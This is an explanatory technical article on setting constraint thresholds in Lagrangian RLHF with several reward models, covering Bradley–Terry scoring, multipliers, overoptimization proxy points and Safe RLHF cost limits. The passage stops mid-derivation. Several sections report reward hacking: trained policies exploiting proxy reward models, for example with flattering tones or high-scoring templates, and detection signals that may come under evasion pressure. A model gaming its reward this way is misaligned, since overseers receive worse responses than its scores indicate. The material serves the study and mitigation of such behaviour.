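# Choosing constraint thresholds for Lagrangian reinforcement learning with several reward models

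## Training a language model under thresholds on several reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The simplest version uses a single score, but developers often want several things from a model, and these can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that refuses to answer, which may be safe but unhelpful.

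One remedy is to train a reward model for each quality and add up the scores with fixed weights. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises one score while requiring the average of each of the others to stay above or below a set threshold. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, called Lagrange multipliers, so that the averages meet their thresholds. This method requires choosing thresholds instead of weights. Each threshold is on the scale of a neural network's output, where it is far from obvious what 0.5 or −3 means.

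### How comparisons become scores

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute score, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. So annotators usually see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one, though Ziegler and colleagues showed them four. The reward model has to infer scores from these choices.

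It does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that also serves to rank sports teams by the results of their matches. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

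Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. These probabilities give score differences some meaning, but they depend on assumptions about annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists these assumptions: every response has a true value, each annotator's perception of that value is shifted by a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a standard logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a different formula. The data are also sparse. A response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to infer its score from features it shares with other responses.

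Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the resulting loss step by step. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all comparisons. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. A cost model is the same kind of network fitted to judgements of harm, so that a higher score means a more harmful response.

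Only the difference between two scores enters this loss. Add to every score some quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt and not on the response, and

$$\begin{aligned}
-\log\sigma\big([r(x,y_c)+f(x)]-[r(x,y_r)+f(x)]\big) &= -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)+f(x)-f(x)\big)\\
&= -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine the offset $f(x)$, however many are collected. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues favour for other reasons, would in principle determine it up to one constant shared by all prompts, but they are not the usual practice.

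In ordinary RLHF, the offset is harmless. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by an offset predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal language model. The offset changes every response's score by the same amount, so the differences between scores stay the same. Implementers therefore set the offset by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, shifted and rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the model they started with. The offset matters under a threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number compared with the average score, and the offset changes that average.

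### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce.

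Let $r_0$ be the score to maximise, $r_1,\dots,r_m$ the scores under constraint, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ their thresholds, and $\beta$ the weight on the KL penalty. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] \ge \theta_i, \quad i=1,\dots,m,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over prompts and over the responses the policy gives to them. A cost model $c$ takes an upper limit, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le d$, which is the same constraint with both signs flipped. There are variants. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, mostly drop $r_0$ and ask for the policy closest to the reference model whose scores reach their thresholds, and in one version the scores have to hit the thresholds exactly.

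The constraint applies to the average cost, so some responses may exceed the limit as long as others make up for them. Dai and colleagues start from a stricter requirement, that no response to any prompt should have a cost above zero, and relax it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every response.

To solve the problem, one folds the constraints into the objective. The Lagrangian, as Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, describe it, is a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint functions, with one multiplier per constraint. Here it reads

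$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]-\theta_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The aim is to find the policy that maximises $L$ when the multipliers are chosen to minimise it. If a policy misses a threshold, the corresponding bracket is negative, and increasing its multiplier lowers $L$ without limit. If the policy meets every threshold, $L$ is lowest when all the multipliers are zero, where it equals the original objective. So the policy with the highest minimum of $L$ is the one that maximises the original objective among policies that meet every threshold.

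With the multipliers held fixed, the thresholds drop out of the policy's training altogether, since $-\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ is a constant. What remains is ordinary RLHF on the combined score $r_0+\sum_i\lambda_i r_i$, and the best policy has an explicit formula, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use to find the multipliers before any training of the language model:

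$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_0(x,y)+\sum_i\lambda_i r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The factor $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A threshold can influence the policy only by way of its multiplier.

### What the multipliers do

Most methods adjust the multipliers as they go, by the rule

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,(\theta_i - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i])\big),$$

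with a step size $\alpha$. The bracket is the violation, the amount by which the average falls short. Moskovitz and colleagues note that it is exactly the negative gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the multiplier, so the rule is plain gradient descent. In each round of training the policy answers a batch of prompts, every reward model scores the answers, the policy takes a small step towards a higher combined score, and each multiplier moves in proportion to its violation. (Both sides are moving at once, and they may circle the solution instead of settling on it.)

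Huang and colleagues fault an earlier method for not keeping the multiplier at or above zero, since the procedure may then solve a different problem. A negative multiplier on a safety score, for example, would train the policy to reduce safety when it exceeds the threshold. Dai and colleagues prevent this by updating the logarithm of the multiplier. Each update adds the product of the step size, the multiplier and the violation to the logarithm, so the multiplier can shrink towards zero without crossing it. They estimate the violation from a moving average of recent costs.

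At the solution, a threshold that the policy satisfies with a margin has a multiplier of zero. The threshold has no effect, because the policy would have satisfied it anyway while optimizing the main score and meeting the other constraints. A positive multiplier means that the average score is exactly at the threshold and that the policy would violate the threshold if the constraint were removed.

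All of this assumes that the thresholds are feasible, meaning that some policy satisfies all of them at once. Thresholds that can each be met alone may be impossible to meet together. Moskovitz and colleagues had this problem when they let a search procedure propose pairs of thresholds for a dialogue model to hit exactly. Some proposals paired a very high score for similarity of wording to a human reply with a very low score for matching its intent, and the model could not in practice achieve both. Runs often spent most of their training on such pairs until the researchers capped each attempt at an eighth of the training steps. Under the basic rule, an infeasible threshold is always violated, so its multiplier keeps growing and the main score counts for less and less. Huang and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that some policy exceeds every threshold by some margin. Under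 that assumption, the order of maximising and minimising makes no difference, and the best policy and the best multipliers are each optimal given the other.

The size of a multiplier at the solution measures how fast the best achievable objective (main score less KL penalty) falls as the threshold rises. Suppose $\theta_i$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The threshold appears in the Lagrangian only in the term $-\lambda_i\theta_i$, so if the policy and multipliers stay fixed, $L$ falls by $\lambda_i\varepsilon$. The policy and multipliers will shift in response, but these shifts hardly change $L$ because the policy was already at its maximum and the multipliers at their minimum. To first order, the best achievable objective therefore falls by $\lambda_i\varepsilon$. If the multiplier on a harm limit is 3, tightening the limit slightly lowers the objective by about three times the change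 in the threshold. This rate rises or stays the same as the limit tightens.

### An example with two responses

Take a single prompt with two possible responses. Response A has reward 2 and cost +1, response B has reward 0 and cost −1, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 1. If $p$ is the probability of A, the average cost is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. From the formula for the best policy,

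$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{e^{2-\lambda}}{e^{0+\lambda}} = e^{2-2\lambda}.$$

Without a cost limit, $\lambda=0$, and the policy picks A about 88% of the time, at an average cost of 0.76. A limit of 0 requires $2p-1=0$, so $p=0.5$. This means $2-2\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=1$. A limit of −0.5 requires $p=0.25$. The odds of picking A are then one to three, so $2-2\lambda=\ln(1/3)\approx-1.10$ and $\lambda\approx1.55$.

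| Cost limit | Probability of A | Multiplier | Reward less KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 or looser | 0.88 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 2.47 | −0.39 |
| below −1 | infeasible | no finite value | none |

The last column supports reading the multiplier as the rate at which the objective worsens as the limit tightens. Tightening the limit from 0 to −0.01 worsens the objective by almost exactly 0.01, as a multiplier of 1 predicts. Tightening it from 0 to −0.5 worsens the objective by 0.63, an average of 1.26 per unit, which lies between the multipliers at the start (1.00) and the end (1.55).

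The update rule finds these multipliers by adjusting them repeatedly. With a step size of 0.1, a limit of 0 and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the average cost initially exceeds the limit by 0.76. The first update therefore raises $\lambda$ to 0.076, which lowers the best policy's probability of A from 0.88 to 0.86. If the policy is re-optimized after each update, $\lambda$ keeps rising towards 1. If $\lambda$ starts at 2, it falls towards 1.

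With a limit of 0, half of the responses still have a cost of +1. If zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful, the policy satisfies the constraint even though those responses are harmful.

### The adaptive KL coefficient

Many people who have trained a language model with RLHF have already used a Lagrange multiplier, perhaps without calling it one. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same KL weight and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they fixed the distance and let the weight vary:

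$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

Suppose the target is 8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), a figure they used for a model writing 24-token continuations, and the policy's divergence from the reference model has reached 10. The relative error of 0.25 exceeds the cap, so the rule clips it to 0.2 and the weight rises by 2%. The weight keeps rising at each update until the divergence returns to the target, and it falls when the divergence is below the target.

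Moskovitz and colleagues observe that this coefficient follows the path of a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint $\mathrm{KL}\le\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}$, with an update that responds to its violation. The update differs from the basic rule only in engineering details. Its step is proportional to the current coefficient, which keeps the coefficient positive, and the cap stops one noisy measurement from moving it far. *Pixelis* (2026) describes the practice as common in RLHF and adds terms for the accumulated error and the latest change in error, to hold the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20.

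### Where the numbers come from

Someone still has to choose a KL target, but its scale is clear. Zero means that the policy has not changed, and a nat is the same size in every experiment. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such zero, so a threshold on its average score needs some other justification, and the literature has several.

Moskovitz and colleagues set each threshold at the proxy point, the score above which further increases are associated with worse outputs. Dai and colleagues have annotators label responses as safe or harmful and train the cost model so that zero separates the two, though they set their own limits at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Huang and colleagues require the trained model's average score to exceed the reference model's by a set margin. Any constant offset in the reward model's scores cancels because it appears in both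 averages. Another way to avoid the offset is to constrain a quantity that can be interpreted directly, such as the share of responses that break a rule or the number of tokens in an answer.

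## Setting each threshold where a reward model stops tracking quality

Developers train against a reward model because people cannot read every response, so its score matters only as a stand-in for human judgement. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with a better response. If training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is called overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If quality stops improving at a definite score, that score is an obvious threshold, because raising the score up to that point still improves the responses, while raising it further does not help and may make them worse.

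To set this kind of threshold, someone has to measure quality during a trial run and record the reward model's score when quality peaks. They do not need to know what 0.5 or −3 means on the reward model's scale.

### How quality rises and falls

Many people had noticed overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it takes a great many human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold model labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons. In most experiments, they then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on one proxy model's score,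 with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold score without training on it.

The gold score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gains and hardly depends on the size of the reward model. The coefficient $\beta$ governs the decline, and it is smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues arrived at this form by trying several, and they concede that it fails close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

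The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1.$$

If $\alpha/\beta = 3$, then $\log d = 2$, so $d$ is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55 nats. The gain falls to zero at $\log d = 3$, where the divergence is about 400 nats.

The same algebra shows that stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. At $k$ times the distance $d$ where the gain peaks, the policy keeps a fraction $k(1-\log k)$ of the maximum gain, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. It keeps 85% at half the peak distance but only 61% at twice the peak distance. The proxy scores in these experiments grew roughly in proportion to $d$, so a score threshold set too low by some factor should also lose less of the gain than one set too high by the same factor.

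The gold score doesn't necessarily peak when a reward model is imperfect. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, at a rate equal to the gold score's share of the total variance. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected gold score, however far training goes. This kind of noise makes the real gain smaller than the proxy gain but never turns it into a loss. For the gold score to decline, the errors must get worse as training proceeds.

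*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found errors that fit this description. The researchers estimated how probable each next token was in the proxy reward model's training data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token with practically no probability there. The share of unsupported responses grew during RL training. The researchers then paired each response with one from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and a gold model preferred the same one. In three runs, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported responses but only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

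One could set the threshold on the KL divergence instead of the score, and some evidence supports this. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain than best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A KL limit found with one method would therefore not work for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. A score threshold therefore seems to transfer between methods better than a KL limit does. A limit on total divergence is also a single number, so it cannot show which of several reward models has gone wrong.

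### Locating the turn for two rewards at once

With only one reward model, setting a threshold at the turning point is hardly different from stopping training early. The argument for thresholds is stronger with several reward models. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that each one stops tracking quality at its own value, so there may be no good time to stop. By the time the slowest score reaches its turning point, the fastest may be well past its own. With a threshold on each score, training can keep raising one while holding another still.

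Their experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was already small when they ran it, and DailyDialog, a set of transcribed conversations between people. The policy reads part of a conversation and writes the next utterance, which two rewards compare with what the person actually said. METEOR, a formula from machine translation research, gives credit for matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score uses a classifier that sorts utterances into categories such as questions and directives. A reply gets 1 if its category matches that of the human reply and 0 otherwise, so an average intent score of 0.48 means that 48% of replies matched.

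Both rewards have a natural zero, unlike the output of a network fitted to pairwise comparisons, so the experiment involved no arbitrary offset.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six automatic measures as their ground truth. Three compare the wording with the human reply (SacreBLEU, BLEU and ROUGE-2), and three reflect variety (vocabulary size, number of unique three-word sequences and maximum length). The researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 over the values observed in the trial runs. They say they were looking for a metric for which Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, not for a model of human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether knowing the turning point helps when there is one, but it is not evidence that overoptimization is common.

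Ten trial runs used no KL penalty, with five training on each reward alone. In both sets the evaluation score rose and then fell, which gives a separate proxy point for each reward. These two points may not be the right pair for training on both rewards together, because the rewards are correlated and training on one also changes the other.

A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose quality is highest when two scores, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1, and falls off as $(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2$. If training on $a$ alone also raises $b$ at half the speed, so that $b=a/2$, quality peaks where $(a-1)^2+(a/2-1)^2$ is smallest, at $a=1.2$. The peak is past $a=1$ because raising $a$ further still brings $b$ closer to 1, which for a while outweighs the harm done by $a$. If training on $a$ instead lowers $b$ at half the speed, so that $b=-a/2$, quality peaks far too early, at $a=0.4$. If training on $a$ doesn't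 change $b$, quality peaks at the right value, $a=1$.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards. They used a polynomial of degree 10, which has 66 coefficients in two variables. A polynomial this flexible can rise steeply where there are no data to constrain it, so they estimated the density of the measurements and masked the surface where it fell below 50 points per square unit. The highest remaining point, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, is a prediction, since none of the runs had passed through it. The researchers call the masking purely heuristic, and the choice of degree seems equally so.

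They then trained with the joint proxy points and with the two separate ones, and the joint points gave better evaluation scores. So it seems that thresholds for correlated rewards should be set together, which is harder with more reward models. A developer with five would need to model the evaluation score as a function of all five rewards, and single-reward runs would cover very little of that five-dimensional space.

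### What is left to maximise

If the thresholds already fix how high each score should go, another criterion is needed to choose among the policies that reach them. Moskovitz and colleagues propose the negative KL divergence from the starting model as the main objective, so that the best policy is the one that reaches the required scores with the lowest divergence. They draw on Gao and colleagues, who treat KL divergence as a resource that training uses up. Without the thresholds, this objective would keep the policy at the starting model, where the divergence is zero.

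They compared several ways of putting this into practice. All of them use proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Method | What it maximises | Condition on each score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Sum of the scores with fixed weights, less an adaptive KL penalty | None |
| µ-PPO | Negative KL divergence | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Negative KL divergence | Exactly the proxy point |
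| All-PPO | Sum of the scores with fixed weights | At most the proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the proxy points, with fixed weights | None |

µ-PPO only forbids scores below the threshold, even though overoptimization means a score is too high. The KL objective pushes scores down, because higher scores generally require more divergence and exceeding the threshold brings no benefit. A score can still exceed its threshold when rewards are correlated. If raising METEOR to 0.23 pulls the intent score past 0.48, the multiplier on intent falls to zero, and only the KL objective is left to bring the score back down.

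ξ-PPO uses an equality constraint, so the multiplier can become negative, and training then lowers a score that has passed its target. This makes sense here because the aim is to keep the score in the range where it tracks quality, though it would be a fault with a safety score.

PPO-SAT resembles ξ-PPO with a penalty in place of the multipliers. It gives the policy a reward of $-\sum_i \alpha_i (r_i-\theta_i)^2$, with fixed weights $\alpha_i$ that someone has to choose. A constraint applies to the average score, but this penalty, as written, applies to each response. The intent score of a single response is either 0 or 1, so with a target of 0.48, a match incurs a penalty of $0.52^2 \approx 0.27$ and a mismatch only $0.48^2 \approx 0.23$. If the code follows the formula, the intent part of the reward favours mismatches, which puts PPO-SAT at a disadvantage that has little to do with the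 choice between multipliers and fixed weights.

### The results with GPT-2

Each method trained for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. µ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The constraints worked roughly as intended. µ-PPO reached or exceeded both thresholds, All-PPO stayed below them, and ξ-PPO approximately hit them. µ-PPO's intent score kept rising past its proxy point, and Moskovitz and colleagues suspect this is why it finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. All-PPO scored lower than both, which they attribute to unstable training. Raising or lowering ξ-PPO's thresholds by 10% reduced its final score.

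The comparison with ordinary PPO matters most to someone choosing a method. PPO needs weights where the constrained methods need thresholds, and finding either takes trial runs. The researchers used ten runs to find the proxy points, so they also allowed ten to pick the best weights for PPO (1.0 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR) and ten for PPO-SAT. More tuning runs therefore cannot explain the advantage of the constrained methods. Their ten runs may still have provided more information, because the surface uses evaluation scores from throughout training, while picking the best weights needs only one result per run.

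Moskovitz and colleagues also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, using three seeds and the settings they had chosen for the shorter runs. ξ-PPO was more stable, as one would expect. Weights that bring the scores to good values after 128,000 steps may push them too far by 384,000, whereas a threshold specifies where the scores should end up, however long training takes.

The experiments used the same six-part metric to set the thresholds, select the weights and grade the results. This is fair to the competing methods, but it doesn't show whether a person would prefer the winner's replies. The sample replies in the appendix are not encouraging. In one conversation, a speaker has just been turned down by New York University. The person in the transcript says sorry, while PPO's reply is a question about what the speaker was trying to hide, and ξ-PPO's is "What did you do?"

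### Searching for the thresholds within one run

Ten trial runs are expensive and may be impractical for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the thresholds during a single run, using the Nelder–Mead method, a 1965 procedure for optimizing a function without computing its gradient.

For two thresholds, the method keeps three candidate pairs, which form the corners of a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy until its scores reach each pair in turn, and the researchers' program computes the evaluation score at each one. The method then replaces the worst corner by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the corners, written as intent and METEOR, are (0.40, 0.16), (0.44, 0.16) and (0.42, 0.20), and the first is the worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.43, 0.18), so the reflected pair is (0.46, 0.20). If this pair scores very well, the method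 also tries one twice as far from the midpoint, at (0.49, 0.22). If it scores badly, the method tries a pair halfway between the midpoint and the old corner, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle towards its best corner.

The starting triangle was crucial. The researchers placed its corners close to the starting model's scores to keep the search away from unreachable pairs. They capped each attempt at an eighth of the run, which is 32,000 steps in a run of 256,000 and leaves room for at least eight attempts. If the policy had not reached a pair by then, the program recorded the policy's current evaluation score. If the search proposed a pair within 5% of one the policy had already reached, the program reused the old evaluation score instead of training the policy back to that point.

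The search reached a strong evaluation score in one run of about 20 hours on a single GPU, while the other approach needed ten trial runs and a final one, at 8 to 10 hours each. This reduced the number of steps from about 1.4 million to 256,000. In one of the runs shown in the paper, the search settled on a local peak of the fitted surface, and in another it found the highest one. The paper cautions that the result may be less impressive than it seems, because the region of achievable threshold pairs was small and there was a fair chance that the starting triangle already contained a decent pair. The paper does not test the method with more than two rewards, where the region would be larger and the search would need a shape with more corners.

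### One score, many policies

The fitted surface and the reuse of old evaluation scores both assume that quality depends only on the reward model scores. But many different policies have an average METEOR score of 0.23 and an average intent score of 0.48, and some of them will write better replies than others. A trial run measures quality only for the policies it produces, and a later run may reach the same scores with a policy of different quality.

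Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much as early stopping would, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Quality therefore peaks at a higher proxy score with a penalty than without one. Moskovitz and colleagues located their proxy points in runs without a KL penalty, then used them in µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, which have KL divergence as their main objective. If Gao and colleagues' finding carries over, those thresholds were somewhat too low, and the policy stopped short of the best quality it could have reached. Judging by the shape of the gold curve, setting a threshold too low sacrifices less quality than setting it too high. Trial runs that more closely resemble the final run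 would avoid the error.

The assumption did worse in a later test with a learned reward model. Dai, Chen and colleagues re-implemented ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method, in a considerably more realistic setting than the original. The policy was Alpaca-7B. A gold model based on Llama 3 8B relabelled 30,000 comparisons, and the researchers fitted proxy models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters to them. To find a proxy point, they trained with PPO and no KL penalty and noted where the gold score began to fall. They repeated this several times and kept the most conservative point, which suggests that the turning point differs from run to run, even with the same reward model.

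The constraint kept the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to establish when overoptimization begins. Response length also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method they tried. ξ-PPO did worse than their own method on both the gold score and the win rate against the original Alpaca-7B. They present its scores as training curves and a bar chart, without giving the numbers in the text.

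This finding is serious, but it does not quite refute the idea. With one reward model and negative KL divergence as the objective, each achievable threshold has, in theory, only one optimal policy. That policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $\lambda$ is set so that the average score meets the threshold. If training had settled on that policy, the gold score would have stopped changing too. A gold score that drifts while the proxy score stays constant means that training was moving among policies with the same average proxy score. Dai, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the instability of Lagrangian methods. Their experiment is therefore evidence against using proxy points with current training, which does not fully converge. It also used only one reward model, so it did not test thresholds with several reward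 models, where they are most useful.

### Finding the turn without a trusted judge

Every version of the method so far needs some access to true quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues name as a weakness. In practice, this would mean periodically pausing training to have people rate responses. A strong language model can do some of the rating. Dai, Chen and colleagues ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter reward model and had GPT-4o compare responses from different stages of training. After 79 steps, the policy won 51% of comparisons against the starting model. After 158 steps it won 47%, although its proxy score had kept rising. The point where quality starts to fall can therefore be detected without a gold model, but two measurements only place it somewhere before step 158, and the differences are small enough that locating it precisely would take many more comparisons.

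A sign of overoptimization that requires no judge during training would be better. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train the reward model to compress each response into an internal representation that keeps what helps to predict preferences and discards the rest. They then measure how far each new response lies from the centre of the starting model's responses in this space, adjusting for how widely those responses spread in each direction. A response counts as an outlier if, assuming a normal distribution, only 1% of the starting model's responses would lie at least as far out. About 1% of the starting model's responses should therefore be outliers, and a share that rises well above this during training is a warning of overoptimization.

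To check this, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses that showed common patterns of reward hacking, a near-synonym for overoptimization. Those responses lay far from the cloud, unlike the trained policy's other responses. The pattern held for four language models and fifteen datasets, but it did not appear in the representations of an ordinary reward model, so a developer would have to train the reward model this way. They suggest using the share of outliers to tune settings and to stop training early. A developer could also set the threshold at the average reward where that share starts to rise, but their experiments do not cover this use.

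Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey other signals of this kind in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. One approach changes the formatting of responses in some tests and damages their meaning in others, and flags a stage of training if the reward gains come from formatting. Another monitors the size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which drops sharply when the policy begins to ignore the prompt and use a template that scores well. They consider KL divergence a poor signal because a policy can, for example, adopt a flattering tone while increasing divergence very little.

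They also warn that any signal used to steer training comes under the same pressure as the reward and may fail for the same reason. This seems to be a reason to use such signals to set thresholds rather than add them to the reward. A developer could use the signal in trial runs to choose the threshold, then leave the signal out of the final training. The policy would then have no gradient pushing it towards responses that escape detection.

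Quality measures separate from the reward model remain hard to replace. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops training runs when their scores on separate evaluations show overoptimization. In simulations with a mixture of healthy and overoptimized runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimized, and it flagged only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Two simpler rules that did not use the evaluations performed worse. Stopping every run at a fixed point flagged far too many healthy runs, and looking for a plateau in the training loss identified only about half as many overoptimized runs as the system did.

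Some researchers have tried to make the turning point matter less instead of finding it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and scored each response by the lowest of the five scores or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a KL weight of 0.01, both rules prevented overoptimization in their experiments without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which did reduce quality. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that retraining the reward model between rounds of policy training also reduces overoptimization, with improvements levelling off after three rounds. Each retraining would require a new proxy point.

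Neither approach fully solves the problem. Dai, Chen and colleagues used ensembles of four reward models as baselines and found that overoptimization still occurred with them, because all four models could overrate the same unfamiliar responses. A developer who uses an ensemble therefore still needs to check quality independently, though perhaps less often than when locating a proxy point.

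## Setting the cost limit at a zero fixed by safety labels

Helpfulness has no obvious minimum standard, so developers who use proxy points have to find each one by watching quality fall in a trial run. Harm is easier to judge in absolute terms. A company usually has written rules about what its model must not produce, and people can apply them to a single response without comparing it to another. If developers can train a cost model so that zero separates responses that break the rules from those that don't, zero is a natural limit and they don't need a trial run to find it.

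Comparisons alone cannot determine where zero cost lies, because adding a constant to every response's cost leaves the comparisons unchanged. Safe RLHF therefore also collects safety labels. Annotators check each response against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and animal abuse, and label it safe if it poses no risk in any category and harmful otherwise. They then rank the responses to each prompt for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness.

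### The imagined borderline response

Write $c(x,y)$ for the cost, $y_h$ for the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ for the less harmful one. The label $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The cost model's loss, averaged over pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(x,y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big).$$

The opening term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The label terms look like a separate classifier, but Dai and colleagues derive them from the same model. Imagine a response $y_0$ exactly on the border between safe and harmful, and define its cost as zero. Labelling $y$ harmful then amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability

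$$\sigma\big(c(x,y)-c(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(c(x,y)\big).$$

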